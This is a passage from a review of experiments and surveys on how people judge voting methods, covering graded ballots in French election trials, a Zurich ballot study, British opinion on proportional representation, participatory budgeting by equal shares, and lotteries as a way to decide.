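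In the questionnaire, 626 people named something they liked about the trial, and about half of them mentioned that somebody had organised it. There were also 247 mentions of being able to express more and 48 of the methods' simplicity. Only 150 people named something they disliked, 75 of them the voting methods. The researchers conclude that voters took "a strong stance" in favour of the new methods. But people who disliked the idea had already had two chances to drop out, and the 1,275 questionnaires came from 28 per cent of those who voted at the six stations. Assessors overheard people leaving the official booths say that one real vote was enough. In a pilot at a university restaurant in Caen, a few participants who objected strongly to the methods also said they did not understand them. Baujard and Igersheim assume that people who knowingly disagreed with a method would have preferred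 to stay away.

A third team tried ranked ballots that day in Faches-Thumesnil, in the north of France. Of the 960 ballots, 67 (7 per cent) were invalid, compared with about 1 per cent for majority judgment and for approval voting and grading. Only 41 per cent of the valid ballots ranked all twelve candidates. Balinski and Laraki, who were advocating a rival method, attribute this to a reluctance to rank many candidates. That is plausible, but voters who ranked only some of the candidates may also have expressed all they wanted to.

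### Longer scales and negative grades

*Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment held for the 2012 election, in which every participant received an approval ballot and one of three grading scales. Voters in Saint-Étienne used grades of 0, 1 and 2, those in Louvigny −1, 0 and 1, and those in Strasbourg every whole number from 0 to 20, the usual range in French schools. On the experimental ballot, the researchers also asked participants how they had just voted officially, and 1,294 of the 2,340 gave a usable answer.

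The researchers used these answers to correct for who took part. Of the participants who said how they had voted, 41 per cent had chosen the Socialist François Hollande, against 33 per cent of all voters at these stations and 29 per cent in France. Each Hollande voter's ballot was therefore counted as about 0.7 of a ballot. This makes the candidates' scores more comparable with the national result, but only if Hollande voters who take part in such trials, and answer the question, grade the candidates as other Hollande voters do. It does not correct opinions about the ballots, because if people curious about voting methods are more likely to take part, they will be over-represented among every candidate's supporters.

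Hollande came first under all the rules, as he did officially, and the first two places did not change under approval voting. Marine Le Pen, who had succeeded her father as the far right's candidate, fell from third place to fifth. Baujard and colleagues call candidates like her "exclusive", because they arouse strong feelings for and against, and call candidates "inclusive" if many people like them without necessarily liking them best. They argue that the two-round system helps exclusive candidates because voters can support only one candidate, so support for an inclusive candidate as a second or third choice isn't counted, and because some people vote tactically for a candidate who can reach the runoff.

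The choice of scale is another difficulty in adopting a graded ballot. The scales −1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2 are arithmetically equivalent, because taking one point off every grade lowers each candidate's total by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. But *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) found that voters distributed the lowest, middle and highest grades differently when the lowest was negative, and that the effect varied by candidate. Unmarked candidates received a 0, which is the bottom of one scale and the middle of the other. Baujard and Igersheim had avoided negative grades in 2007 partly because an unknown candidate whom most voters left blank could beat a well-known one with many enemies.

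Replacing three grades with twenty-one made no comparable difference to the results, but voters contradicted themselves more often, for example by approving one candidate and not another, then giving the second a higher grade. According to Baujard and colleagues, earlier field and online trials had shown that citizens prefer grading to less expressive ballots, longer scales to shorter ones up to a point, and scales with negative grades to scales without. The last preference conflicts with the researchers' own reservations about negative grades.

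Researchers ran further trials during the French presidential elections of 2017 and 2022. One online ballot in 2017 let voters give each candidate 1, 0 or −0.5, so disapproval subtracted half as much as approval added. In November 2022, in his introduction to a reissue of the 2014 paper on the 2012 trial, Samuel Ferey was still looking forward to a comparison of the 2012, 2017 and 2022 trials that would test whether the 2012 results hold up.

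### Four ballots in Zurich

The French questionnaires had no question about whether people would accept a decision made with the new ballots. In July 2021, researchers asked 120 people a version of that question in an online experiment with ETH Zurich's Decision Science Laboratory. The participants came from 22 countries, and their average age was 25. They voted on which colours they liked and on four COVID-19 questions about vaccines, intensive care, protective measures and lockdowns, each with five possible answers.

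Each participant used four ballots in turn. On the first they chose one option. The researchers call this majority voting, although the option with the most votes need not have a majority. On the second they approved of, disapproved of or stayed neutral on each option. On the third they scored each option from 0 to 4. On the last, a modified Borda count, they ranked as many options as they liked. The lowest-ranked option earned one point, the one above it two points, and so on, and unranked options earned nothing.

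Participants then rated each method from 0 to 4 on a single statement, which began "I would comply with the result and accept it as fair" and continued that the result reflected their own and others' opinions. The researchers justified combining these ideas by citing the Swiss survey of municipal decisions, in which answers about fairness, acceptance and representation were correlated. But a single rating cannot accurately express the view of someone who would comply with a result they thought unfair. The table shows the median ratings, first by subject and then by whether the participant's favourite option stayed the same across the four ballots.

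| Ballot | Colours | COVID-19 | Favourite stayed the same | Favourite changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Approve, neutral, disapprove | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score from 0 to 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Rank | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The median ratings were identical on colours, although a comparison of all the ratings put scoring slightly ahead and the single-choice ballot slightly behind. The single-choice ballot's median was two points lower than the others on COVID-19, but medians from a small group can exaggerate such gaps. The researchers' tests found that scoring and ranking did better than the single-choice ballot, but found no clear difference between the single-choice and three-answer ballots.

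The researchers think that the single-choice ballot lost support because people disagreed more sharply about the pandemic. A person who strongly opposes a lockdown can give it a low score or leave it unranked on other ballots, but can't distinguish a hated option from a tolerable one on a single-choice ballot. This fits the previous section's finding that the planners cared a good deal about last places. The winning option also changed with the ballot on some of the COVID-19 questions, and changed least on protective measures, where opinions were least divided. However, the two subjects differ in importance, complexity and how much people disagree about them, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The Swiss respondents who rated a simple majority almost as highly as a ranking had neither used the ballots nor had to decide anything as divisive as a lockdown.

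About a third of the participants did not keep the same favourite across the four ballots. They rated scoring and ranking significantly lower than the consistent participants did, and their ratings for ranking were not clearly higher than those for choosing one. The researchers interpret the changing favourites as a sign of unsettled preferences. People with unsettled preferences may find a detailed ballot burdensome because it requires distinctions they haven't made. This explanation is reasonable, but a favourite can also change because a participant was tired, misread the instructions, or liked two options equally and did not always put the same one first. The researchers also found that people who gave high scores to several options rated scoring best, while those who gave high scores to few options or to almost all of them liked it less.

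All participants used the ballots in the same order, from the simplest to the most demanding, and rated them together at the end. After using three more detailed ballots, they may have found the first one crude. This can't fully explain its low rating for COVID-19, since participants gave the same ballot a median of 3 for colours, but the order could have widened the gap. Most participants were also young and well educated, and they judged the ballots in one short session, before habit could change their opinion. Older voters might not find four new formats worth the effort.

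### Liking a ballot and accepting a count

The Zurich researchers compared ballots and deliberately left aside how the votes would be counted. Participants therefore said whether they would comply with "the result" without seeing one or comparing different ways of counting the same votes. A voting rule includes the count, and people may like marking a ballot but object to how it is counted.

The ranked ballots from Faches-Thumesnil produce different winners depending on how they are counted. Sarkozy wins if the count repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places, as ranked-choice voting does, but Bayrou wins if it repeatedly removes the candidate with the most last places. Voters would have had the same experience at the booth either way, and would have given the same answers to any question about the ballot.

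Graded ballots have the same problem. Suppose five neighbours grade two projects from 0 to 4. Three give a playground 3 and two give it 0, while all five give a library 2. Evaluative voting adds the grades, so the library wins by 10 to 9, but majority judgment compares the medians, so the playground wins by 3 to 2. Even if the two neighbours who gave the playground 0 enjoyed grading the projects, that would not make them accept a count that ignores how strongly they object.

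The French trials explained the count to voters. The 2002 ballot stated that the candidate with the most crosses wins, and the Orsay team described its method in letters and at a public meeting. But Baujard and Igersheim concede that correctly marked ballots can't prove that people fully understood the rule. Majority judgment's medians and tie-breaks are harder to follow than a total, so a voter can fill in the ballot in a minute without knowing how the winner is chosen.

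A binding vote would also change how people use the ballot. Balinski and Laraki relied on sincere answers to compare methods, and they accept that some people would have graded tactically in a binding vote. In the example, the three supporters of the playground could win under evaluative voting by lowering the library's grade to 0. People who like a graded ballot because it records what they think might like it less once they notice others grading tactically.

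In the 2007 questionnaire, voters most often praised the methods for letting them say more about the candidates. That is a reason to use more expressive ballots, but it doesn't show whether to add up the grades or take the median.

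## Public support for proportional results

Adding up grades and taking the median both produce a single winner, and people who wanted something else get nothing. A vote that fills several seats or funds several projects can give the losers a share too. Suppose a parliament has ten seats, and four parties win 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the votes. Proportional representation gives groups of voters seats in proportion to their numbers, so the parties get four, three, two and one. Under plurality in ten single-seat districts (first past the post, in British usage), the result depends on where each party's voters live. If the parties' shares are the same in every district, the largest party wins all ten seats with 40 per cent of the votes. A common measure of disproportionality adds up the gaps between each party's share of votes and share of seats, then halves the total. It is 60 per cent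 for this plurality result and zero for the proportional one.

Surveys on this subject often mix three attitudes. Some people want seats to match votes and have no view on how to achieve it. Others want a particular system, such as the party lists of the Netherlands or the ranked ballots of Ireland. Still others want parties to govern together, which proportional results usually require. In the example, no party has the six seats needed for a majority, and the three smaller parties could govern without the largest. A person may want seats to match votes and still dislike coalitions.

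### What people say when asked

The longest record comes from the British Social Attitudes survey, which the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) has run since 1983. Respondents read that some people want to change the system for electing the House of Commons "to allow smaller political parties to get a fairer share of MPs", while others want to keep it "to produce effective government". They say which view is closer to their own. *British Social Attitudes 43* (Curtice, Scholes and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53 per cent chose change in the latest annual round, which ran from 26 August to 6 October 2025.

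| Year | Change the system | Keep it as it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 39% | 54% |
| 1998 | 32% | 63% |
| 2011 | 27% | 66% |
| 2017 | 43% | 49% |
| 2021 | 51% | 44% |
| 2023 | 53% | 40% |
| 2024 | 60% | 36% |
| 2025 | 53% | 40% |

Support for change was lowest in 2011, the year British voters rejected ranked-choice voting in a referendum. It was highest after the 2024 general election, when Labour won 63 per cent of the seats with 34 per cent of the votes, and Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, won 1 per cent of the seats with 14 per cent. Interviewers surveyed people face to face until 2019, but most respondents have answered online since 2020. NatCen did not ask this question between 2017 and 2021, so the first majority for change appeared the first time the question was asked under the new method. The new method may account for some of the rise.

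The question links changing the voting system to fairness for small parties, and keeping it to effective government. It therefore measures how people weigh fairness to small parties against effective government, and it never mentions proportional representation or coalitions. Focaldata's *Has the time come for proportional representation* reports that when the polling company asked the same question, only a third chose change and 44 per cent chose the existing system. More than a fifth chose neither, compared with 7 per cent in the 2025 survey. The two samples may differ, or Focaldata may have made it easier not to choose. YouGov's *31% of Reform UK voters now back retaining first past the post* reports on a question about proportional representation itself. Since the 2024 election, 45 to 48 per cent of Britons have favoured it and about a quarter have preferred first past the post, so more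 than a quarter have supported neither.

Voters in referendums choose between particular systems and often keep the one they have. In the Canadian province of British Columbia, 58 per cent voted for a proportional system in 2005, just short of the 60 per cent required. In 2018, 61 per cent voted to keep first past the post. Ireland already had proportional representation when its government proposed replacing it with first past the post in 1968, and 61 per cent voted against. New Zealanders, who adopted a proportional system in 1993, voted in 2011 to keep it.

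In the United States, where single-seat districts are the norm, public debate is mostly about how politicians draw district boundaries. Concerns about fairness affect whether Americans support a new map, but the size of this effect depends on how polarised the parties are and how strongly a person identifies with one. This is evidence that some Americans care whether seats match votes, but not that they want a new electoral system.

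### Party advantage and distrust

The British figures also show how far people's answers follow the interests of their party.

| Supporters of | Wanted change in 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform UK | 63% | 79% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 24% | 52% | 44% |
| Liberal Democrats | 71% | 55% | 60% |
| Labour | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Greens | 81% | 90% | 76% |

Conservative support for change more than doubled after the party's heaviest defeat. Reform's supporters became much less keen on change once their party led the polls and stood to gain from first past the post. Among people who had voted Reform in 2024, YouGov found that support for first past the post rose from 17 per cent in January 2025 to 31 per cent about a year later. Some groups in the table are small, and Reform's 2023 figure comes from only 54 people, but these shifts are too large and too well timed to be chance.

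Self-interest does not fully explain public support for proportional results. Just after Labour won a share of seats almost twice its share of votes in 2024, 55 per cent of its supporters said they wanted to change the voting system. They may have remembered the party's four previous defeats or expected it to lose again, but a purely selfish Labour voter would have been happy with the system that year.

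Distrust of politics is another possible source of support. NatCen's *Britain's democracy* (2025) reports both the record 60 per cent for change and a record low in trust, with only 12 per cent trusting governments to put the nation's interests above their party's most of the time. NatCen's *Low trust in governments drives growing demand in electoral reform* makes a causal claim in its title that is plausible, but the two trends could share a cause. NatCen attributes the loss of trust partly to dissatisfaction with the health service, the economy and Brexit, and people unhappy about these may welcome any change to how the country chooses its governments. Such people would add to the figure for change without caring much whether seats match votes.

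### When a party gains from an unfair count

In real elections, disproportional systems usually favour large parties, so it is hard to tell whether a large party's satisfied supporters like the system on principle or because it gives their party more seats. Democratic Audit's *Citizen assessment of the political system is fostered by rational considerations* (2016) suggests that voters might want their party to have more seats than its votes justify, since people who divide money in experiments tend to favour supporters of their own party.

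Plescia, Blais and Högström (2020) tested this in *Do people want a 'fairer' electoral system*, a survey experiment in Austria, Ireland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Plescia and Blais (2018) describe the Austrian version in *A voting experiment on the input and output of electoral systems*. Respondents voted in an imaginary election between three or five parties with different positions on taxes and social benefits. Some voted for one party and others ranked them all. The researchers then showed each respondent a randomly chosen result, in which the respondent's party had won either 14 or 44 per cent of the votes and seats were either proportional to votes or not. This separated the effect of party size from the effect of proportionality. Respondents rated their satisfaction with the voting rules they had just used from 0 to 10, then took part in a second election.

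People were more satisfied when their party did well, but *Voters dislike disproportionality in electoral systems*, the researchers' summary, reports that the differences were not very large. Disproportional results lowered satisfaction among supporters of small parties and also among supporters of large parties, which gained seats from them. Each person's satisfaction also tended to fall when they went from a proportional election to a disproportional one, rise when they went the other way, and not change significantly when both elections were of the same kind. In the Austrian version, people were also happier with five parties than with three, but no happier with a ranked ballot than with a single vote.

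Proportionality mattered even more to the British, who do not have it, than to Austrians and Swedes, who are used to it. Plescia and colleagues had expected the opposite. They conclude that there was little status quo bias, but warn against drawing firm conclusions from four countries. Their finding does not contradict the referendum results, because people can notice that an announced result is lopsided and still hesitate to replace a system they know.

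The main question was about satisfaction, and the researchers infer a concern for fairness from the answers and from ratings of the result and of how votes became seats. This inference is reasonable for people whose party gained, since they had no selfish reason to complain. But the parties were imaginary, so nobody had much loyalty to them. The scenarios also varied votes and seats without varying who would govern, so they did not test the main benefit that defenders of disproportional systems offer in return for the lost fairness, which is a strong single-party government.

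In *Are voters' views about proportional outcomes shaped by partisan preferences*, Blais, Sevi and Plescia (2021) asked respondents to react to six possible results during the 2019 Canadian federal election campaign. The respondent's party did as well as the polls suggested, six points better or six points worse, and in each case the seats were either proportional or not. Respondents slightly preferred proportional results, though this depended partly on how their own party fared. They cared most about which party was likely to form the government.

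In *What Kind of Electoral Outcome do People Think is Good for Democracy*, Blais, Bol and colleagues showed 15,414 people in 15 West European countries, most of which have proportional systems, the votes, seats and government from real elections. They left out the names of the country and the parties so that party loyalty would not affect the answers. Respondents did not clearly favour either a proportional or a majoritarian model of democracy. They paid more attention to the government than to the parliament, and preferred a majority government with few parties and broad popular support. Proportional systems tend to produce governments with broad support but more parties, while first past the post tends to produce governments with few parties but narrower support. Asking only whether seats should match votes therefore leaves out much of what people care about in an election.

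### Dividing a budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects the city should pay for. This gives a cleaner test of whether people want proportional results than an election does, because no government has to be formed. Most cities use a greedy count, which funds the project with the most votes, then the next, and so on, skipping any that no longer fit the budget.

Suppose 100 residents have 10,000 francs to spend, and every project costs 2,000. Sixty residents live in the north and vote for the same five northern projects, while the 40 southerners vote for five southern ones. The greedy count funds projects in order of votes, so the five northern projects, with 60 votes each against 40 for the southern ones, use up the whole budget.

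The method of equal shares gives each resident an equal part of the budget, here 100 francs, to be spent only on projects that the resident voted for. The 60 northerners each pay 33.33 francs per project, so their money runs out after three projects. The 40 southerners each pay 50 francs per project, so theirs runs out after two. The north therefore gets three fifths of the budget and the south two fifths, matching their shares of the population.

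When residents' votes overlap less neatly, some supporters of a project may already have spent most of their share. They pay what they have left, and the others cover the difference. The version cities use next funds whichever affordable project requires the least from individual supporters per franc of its cost, which favours projects with many supporters who still have money. If money remains at the end because no group has enough left for another project, the count restarts with a slightly larger share for everyone. This repeats until a further increase would overspend the budget.

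Dominik Peters and two colleagues, who proposed the method in 2021, proved that it meets a formal standard of proportionality. Roughly, if a group's combined shares would pay for a set of projects that all its members want, at least one member must benefit from the result at least as much as they would have from that set. This rules out cases like the greedy result above, but it does not guarantee every member an equal benefit.

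### How students judged the two results

Peters also worked on the first experiment on what voters think of the method, described in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023). In March 2023, 180 students in Zurich voted on how to spend an imaginary 60,000 francs on 24 projects across the city's four districts. Most of the projects came from a real vote, and the students could earn up to 20 francs more if the money went to projects they had chosen. Only 16 of them had heard of participatory budgeting before.

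The students first voted with six ballots, and most wanted a city to have voters either rank five projects or divide ten points among five. They found it easiest to select any number of projects, but recommended that ballot least. They tended to recommend ballots that expressed their preferences well, and ease of use did not predict their recommendations. However, they all used the ballots in the same order, starting with the one they recommended least. The counting method had a larger effect on which projects won than the choice of ballot did.

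The researchers then showed each student two results, labelled only A and B, from simulated votes on the same projects. A came from the greedy count and B from equal shares. Students rated both from 1 to 5, first without any explanation.

| | Greedy count | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 2.83 | 3.44 |
| Fairness before an explanation | 2.99 | 3.61 |
| Fairness after an explanation | 2.97 | 3.93 |

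Yang and colleagues also write that 87 per cent of the students found equal shares fairer before the explanation. That figure probably includes people who rated the two equally. If 87 per cent had rated equal shares at least one point higher, the other 13 per cent would have had to rate it nearly two points lower on average to produce an average gap of only 0.62.

To find out how closely the ratings followed self-interest, the researchers counted how many of each student's five chosen projects were funded in each result. Students who gained more from the greedy result tended to rate it fairer, with a correlation of 0.21 (on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For equal shares the correlation was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Under both methods, satisfaction ratings followed personal gains more closely than fairness ratings did, and the link was strongest under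 the greedy count. The researchers suggest that people judged equal shares from the community's point of view. This may be right, but personal gain explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in fairness ratings even for the greedy result, and with 180 people the difference between the two correlations could partly be chance.

The greedy count is also much easier to follow. In the group that read how both methods work, 87 per cent said they understood the greedy count well, against 49 per cent for equal shares. Yet after the explanation, this group's fairness rating of equal shares rose from 0.54 to 1.03 on a scale from −2 to 2, while its rating of the greedy count barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.16. A second group saw how much money went to projects that each simulated voter had supported, and its rating of equal shares rose from 0.63 to 0.80. A third group saw how the money was spread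 over districts and types of project. Its rating of equal shares rose from 0.64 to 0.97, and its rating of the greedy count fell from about neutral to −0.31.

This experiment is the best evidence here that knowledge increases support for proportional methods, and it suggests that people need not fully understand a method to think it fair. But every student received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much ratings would have changed if the researchers had asked twice without explaining anything. The text about equal shares also described dividing the budget among voters and splitting costs equally, which may sound fair even to people who haven't thought about the consequences.

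It is also unclear what the students liked about the proportional result. Half of them saw results from simulated voters who had chosen projects at random, so there were no groups with shared interests to represent. In that vote, both methods selected the same seven projects and differed only in how they allocated the remaining 20,000 francs.

| Project | District | Cost in francs | Votes | Funded by |
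|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car sharing for young people | South | 10,000 | 25 | Greedy count |
| More night buses | North | 10,000 | 24 | Greedy count |
| Bike lanes | East | 5,000 | 24 | Equal shares |
| Closet for swapping used goods | East | 5,000 | 22 | Equal shares |
| Bird houses | West | 5,000 | 21 | Equal shares |
| Safe bike paths | North | 5,000 | 20 | Equal shares |

The greedy count gave the eastern district nothing, which students could see because their table listed each project's district. Equal shares served all four districts, funded eleven projects instead of nine, and satisfied 87 votes with money that the greedy count used to satisfy 49. A student could prefer equal shares for any of these reasons without having a view on proportional representation. The other half of the students saw a vote in which the simulated residents did favour particular districts and types of project,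 which is closer to the situation the method was designed for.

Supporters of the greedy count could still object that car sharing had more votes than any of the four projects that replaced it. They would need to justify why a project that costs twice as much should not need more votes. Defenders of equal shares would have to explain to 25 people why bird houses won with 21 votes. The students judged these results as outsiders, with none of their own money involved. In 2023 the Swiss town of Aarau used equal shares to divide a real budget, and residents could see which of their own projects had lost.

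## Public acceptance of lotteries as a way to decide

When there is only one thing to decide, such as who becomes mayor, a city can't split the result between two groups of residents as it could split a budget. The closest it can get to a proportional result is to give each group a share of the chance of winning.

People use lotteries for three purposes: to allot goods that can't be divided, such as donor kidneys or school places; to choose the people who decide, as with juries and citizens' assemblies (sortition); and to make the decision itself. Someone who accepts a lottery for one purpose may reject it for another, and most of the experiments are about allotting goods.

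### Drawing one ballot

Random dictatorship is the simplest voting rule that decides by lottery. Everyone votes for one option, officials draw one ballot at random, and the option on that ballot wins. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want a bridge and 40 want a ferry. Under majority rule the bridge wins, but under random dictatorship the ferry has a 40 per cent chance. If the same residents split the same way on ten decisions, the smaller group can expect to win about four instead of none.

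The main theoretical argument for the rule is that it gives voters no reason to vote dishonestly. A ballot matters only if officials draw it, and then it settles the decision, so voters can do no better than to name their favourite. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, when there are at least three options and voters rank them without ties, only rules of this type both remove every incentive to misreport a ranking and always elect an option if everybody ranks it first. These include rules that give some voters' ballots a better chance of being drawn than others.

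However, random dictatorship satisfies fewer people on average than majority rule. Majority rule gives 60 of the 100 residents what they want. Random dictatorship satisfies 60 people six times in ten and 40 people four times in ten, which averages 52. It also counts only each voter's favourite. In the earlier example with nine voters, A would have a four-ninths chance of winning, although five voters like it least, and the compromise B would have only a two-ninths chance. The Zurich students who chose winners for strangers would probably have objected to that. An option that one voter in a million supports has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, however dangerous it is.

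### When the arguments are equally strong

In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) ran ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students, on whether people are willing to decide by coin toss when neither side has the stronger claim. In the first, a 32-year-old man and a 69-year-old woman reach a hospital after a car crash, and only one intensive-care bed is free. The man caused the crash but has more years ahead of him. One group of students judged whether the argument for either patient was stronger. Another group chose between saving the woman, saving the man and tossing a coin. Later experiments asked the same two questions about other situations.

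| Case | Judged the arguments equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care bed | 59% | 17% |
| Intensive-care bed, asking what is fairest | 76% | 36% |
| One kidney for two patients | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Going to a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

The gap was statistically significant only in the medical cases. Because different people answered the two questions, we can't tell from the table how many people thought the arguments equal and still refused the coin. Refusing it can be consistent, since someone who finds two options equally good may pick either one. But each patient has a claim to be saved, and only the coin gives both a chance.

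The reluctance to toss a coin was hard to remove. It was just as strong when the patient who lost would go to an older unit with a 40 per cent chance of survival, rather than a new one with an 80 per cent chance. When the two doctors firmly held opposite views, 48 per cent chose the coin, compared with 23 per cent in the ordinary version. Students who read about two middle-aged women with nothing to distinguish them rated the acceptability of a coin toss at only 3.0 out of 10. Those who had first read about the young man and the older woman rated the same toss at 5.5, apparently because the comparison made them notice that they had no reason to prefer either of the two women.

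Acceptance depended heavily on how the option was worded. Only 30 per cent chose to "toss a coin", but 67 per cent agreed to use "a random device" and 78 per cent to give both patients an equal chance. Keren and Teigen conclude that people approve of the principle but dislike the practice. Alternatively, some students may have taken "an equal chance" to mean treating the patients with equal care, since the phrase doesn't mention a draw.

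The paper's subtitle calls coin tosses "inappropriate but fair", but the students' answers support "fair" only in a limited sense. Students most often ranked the coin as the fairest of four ways to leave the decision to chance. But when students rated the fairness of letting a coin decide who got the bed, the average was 2.8 out of 10. The researchers explain this by distinguishing an equal distribution of chances, which a coin provides, from a proper procedure, which people expect to rest on reasons.

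People found a coin flip more acceptable when the doctor allotting the kidney was a distant relative of one of the patients. Its acceptability rose from 3.7 to 5.5, about level with choosing either patient. A coin flip can't favor a relative, so it protects people from a biased judge. Chance may therefore be more acceptable to people who distrust whoever would otherwise decide.

### Draws for money

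People seem more willing to accept a draw in games where nobody has a better claim than anyone else. In one game that Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) studied in *Fair Procedures*, one player proposes an agreement and the other accepts or rejects it. Both gain if they agree, but each prefers a different agreement. The working-paper version, *Fair Procedures. Evidence from Games Involving Lotteries*, reports that adding an unbiased draw to the possible proposals led to much the same pattern of acceptance and rejection as adding an unbiased division of the money. An unbiased draw still leaves one player better off, so the players were treating an equal chance as a substitute for an equal result. It also mattered to them that the draw was unbiased.

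In *Rituals of reason*, Bouacida and Foucart (2025) ran two experiments in which participants chose how to give a reward to half of them, either by an open lottery or by another procedure that was just as unpredictable and gave them the same chance of success. Participants tended to avoid the lottery, especially when the alternative resembled a contest of merit. The second experiment, in August 2023, used a representative sample of 600 US residents, so the aversion isn't limited to students.

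Overconfidence did not explain the aversion to lotteries, and giving people some control over the lottery reduced it. In the 2022 version of the study, participants also avoided other obviously arbitrary procedures. People therefore seem to object less to luck than to procedures that are obviously not based on reasons. The study's title comes from the philosopher Jon Elster, who wrote that "rather than accept the limits of reason, we prefer the rituals of reason".

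### Voting or flipping a coin

In *Flip a coin or vote?*, Hoffmann and Renes (2021) put 150 people in Mannheim into groups of three to decide whether to carry out a joint project. The project would bring each member a gain or a loss of up to €7, and members knew only their own amount. In each of 18 rounds, they chose between two of four methods for making the decision: a majority vote, a coin toss, never carrying out the project, and a procedure in which members reported what the project was worth to them and then paid or received money depending on the reports. The computer then applied the choice of one member picked at random, a rule known as random dictatorship.

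In the first twelve rounds, members chose a method before learning their own amounts, and they overwhelmingly preferred the vote or the payment procedure to the coin. In the last six, they learned their amounts first, and most still preferred a method that gave them some influence, whether they stood to gain or lose. The four versions of the experiment differed in the possible gains and losses, and this preference was less clear in two of them.

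Self-interest predicts most of these choices. If each of the other two members is equally likely to be for or against the project, a vote gives a member the result they want three times in four, failing only when both others oppose them. A coin gives them that result half the time. Random dictatorship would do so two times in three, because the member's own ballot is drawn a third of the time and the drawn ballot agrees with it in half of the remaining cases.

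A coin toss is more attractive to someone who expects to lose the vote. In one version, only a quarter of members would gain from the project, by €7 each. If everyone voted in their own interest, the project had only a 44 per cent chance of passing even with such a member's vote in favour, so a coin toss gave that member better odds. In practice, enough people voted for a project that would cost them money that the vote was worth €3.79 on average to a member who would gain, compared with €3.50 for the coin toss. Participants who stood to gain also preferred the coin toss to never carrying out the project.

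Hoffmann and Renes give good evidence that people want influence over a decision, but not that they dislike chance. A participant who cared only about money would have made much the same choices. The study also can't show how people would judge random dictatorship, which, unlike a coin toss, gives an option a better chance the more supporters it has.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly selected members of the public to hear evidence, discuss an issue and make recommendations. Europe has had well over a hundred at national or regional level since 2000, most of them after 2015. For *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (2023), Pilet, Bol and colleagues surveyed representative samples in 15 West European countries, from Norway to Greece. They examined whether assemblies appeal to people dissatisfied with politics,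 and whether supporters like the institution itself or the policies they expect from it.

Assemblies could win back some disaffected citizens, but Pilet and colleagues found that support often depends on expecting a favourable policy. People who did not take part may therefore reject an assembly's conclusions if they dislike them. A survey of support for assemblies in general can't test this, because respondents haven't yet faced a decision that went against them.

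Even firm support for assemblies would not show that people want chance to make decisions. An assembly uses chance to choose its members, who then give reasons and usually vote. In a large assembly, chance also has little effect on the result. Suppose a large population is split 60 to 40, like the 100 residents, and assembly members vote as they would have at home. A one-member assembly, which is a random dictatorship, gives the minority a 40 per cent chance of winning. That chance falls to about 25 per cent with 11 members and about 2 per cent with 101. Discussion may change members' minds, which is a reason to hold an assembly but is unrelated to the draw.

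### A tie, a kidney and a constitution

People do not always accept chance, even to break a tie. They accepted it for choosing between a play and a concert, but not always when more was at stake. In 1968 Italy won a semi-final of the European football championship on a coin toss, and the organisers afterwards replaced the coin with penalty kicks. Keren and Teigen argue that penalties also depend heavily on luck, but that the skill involved makes this less obvious. Economists' procedures for assigning school places often use lotteries to separate pupils with equal priority. According to a 2024 version of *Rituals of Reason*, critics have attacked this feature and blocked many of the procedures because of it. Parents may doubt that the pupils really were equal. A priority system can produce ties by ignoring differences between children, and people can reasonably object to its categories without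 objecting to the lottery.

The life-or-death cases are harder because the moral argument for a lottery is strongest there. After a shipwreck in 1841, an American court convicted a man who had helped throw people out of an overcrowded lifeboat, and the judge held that those on board should have drawn lots because they had equal rights. Yet most of the Dutch students refused to let a coin allot a bed or a kidney. They may have felt that a coin toss treats a life carelessly, or that it leaves nobody responsible for the result. Keren and Teigen consider the coin the most sensible choice in these cases. Doctors who insist on finding a reason may give a small difference too much weight or act on a prejudice they haven't noticed. One defense of the students is that a hospital should agree on its criteria beforehand and use chance only for patients whom those criteria can't separate.

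For large political decisions, the closest evidence is a Swiss survey that the economists Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey published in 1997. When they asked a large representative sample how the country should choose a site for nuclear waste, only 26 per cent found a lottery acceptable. Respondents preferred negotiation, the existing procedure (which ends with a vote in parliament) and even a decision by foreign experts. A lottery has some appeal for allotting a burden like a nuclear site, because every region has an equal claim to avoid it.

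A constitutional question has no such claimants. If 5 per cent of voters want to abolish elections, random dictatorship gives them a 5 per cent chance of winning each vote and a 64 per cent chance of winning at least once in twenty votes. Constitutions usually protect minorities by making changes harder, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority in parliament. Random dictatorship would instead let any minority change the rules for everyone with a lucky draw. Opponents of chance have a better argument here than in the hospital, because the arguments are not balanced and the draw would disregard the judgement of 95 per cent of voters.

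## Self-interest and fairness when people choose a voting rule

A person may prefer a voting rule because they agree with its principle or because they expect to win under it, and often both reasons apply. The people in Mannheim who preferred a vote to a coin toss also had more influence over the vote, and British support for electoral reform changes with the parties' prospects.

In *Citizens' preferences about voting rules*, Blais, Laslier and colleagues (2015) looked for both self-interest and fairness motives during the 2012 French presidential election. In the three weeks before the first round, visitors to their website read about four rules, voted for the real candidates under each, and chose their favourite. Among the 5,154 people in the final analysis, weighted to match the official first-round result, 41 per cent preferred ranked-choice voting, 27 per cent approval voting, 24 per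 cent the official two-round system and 8 per cent plurality.

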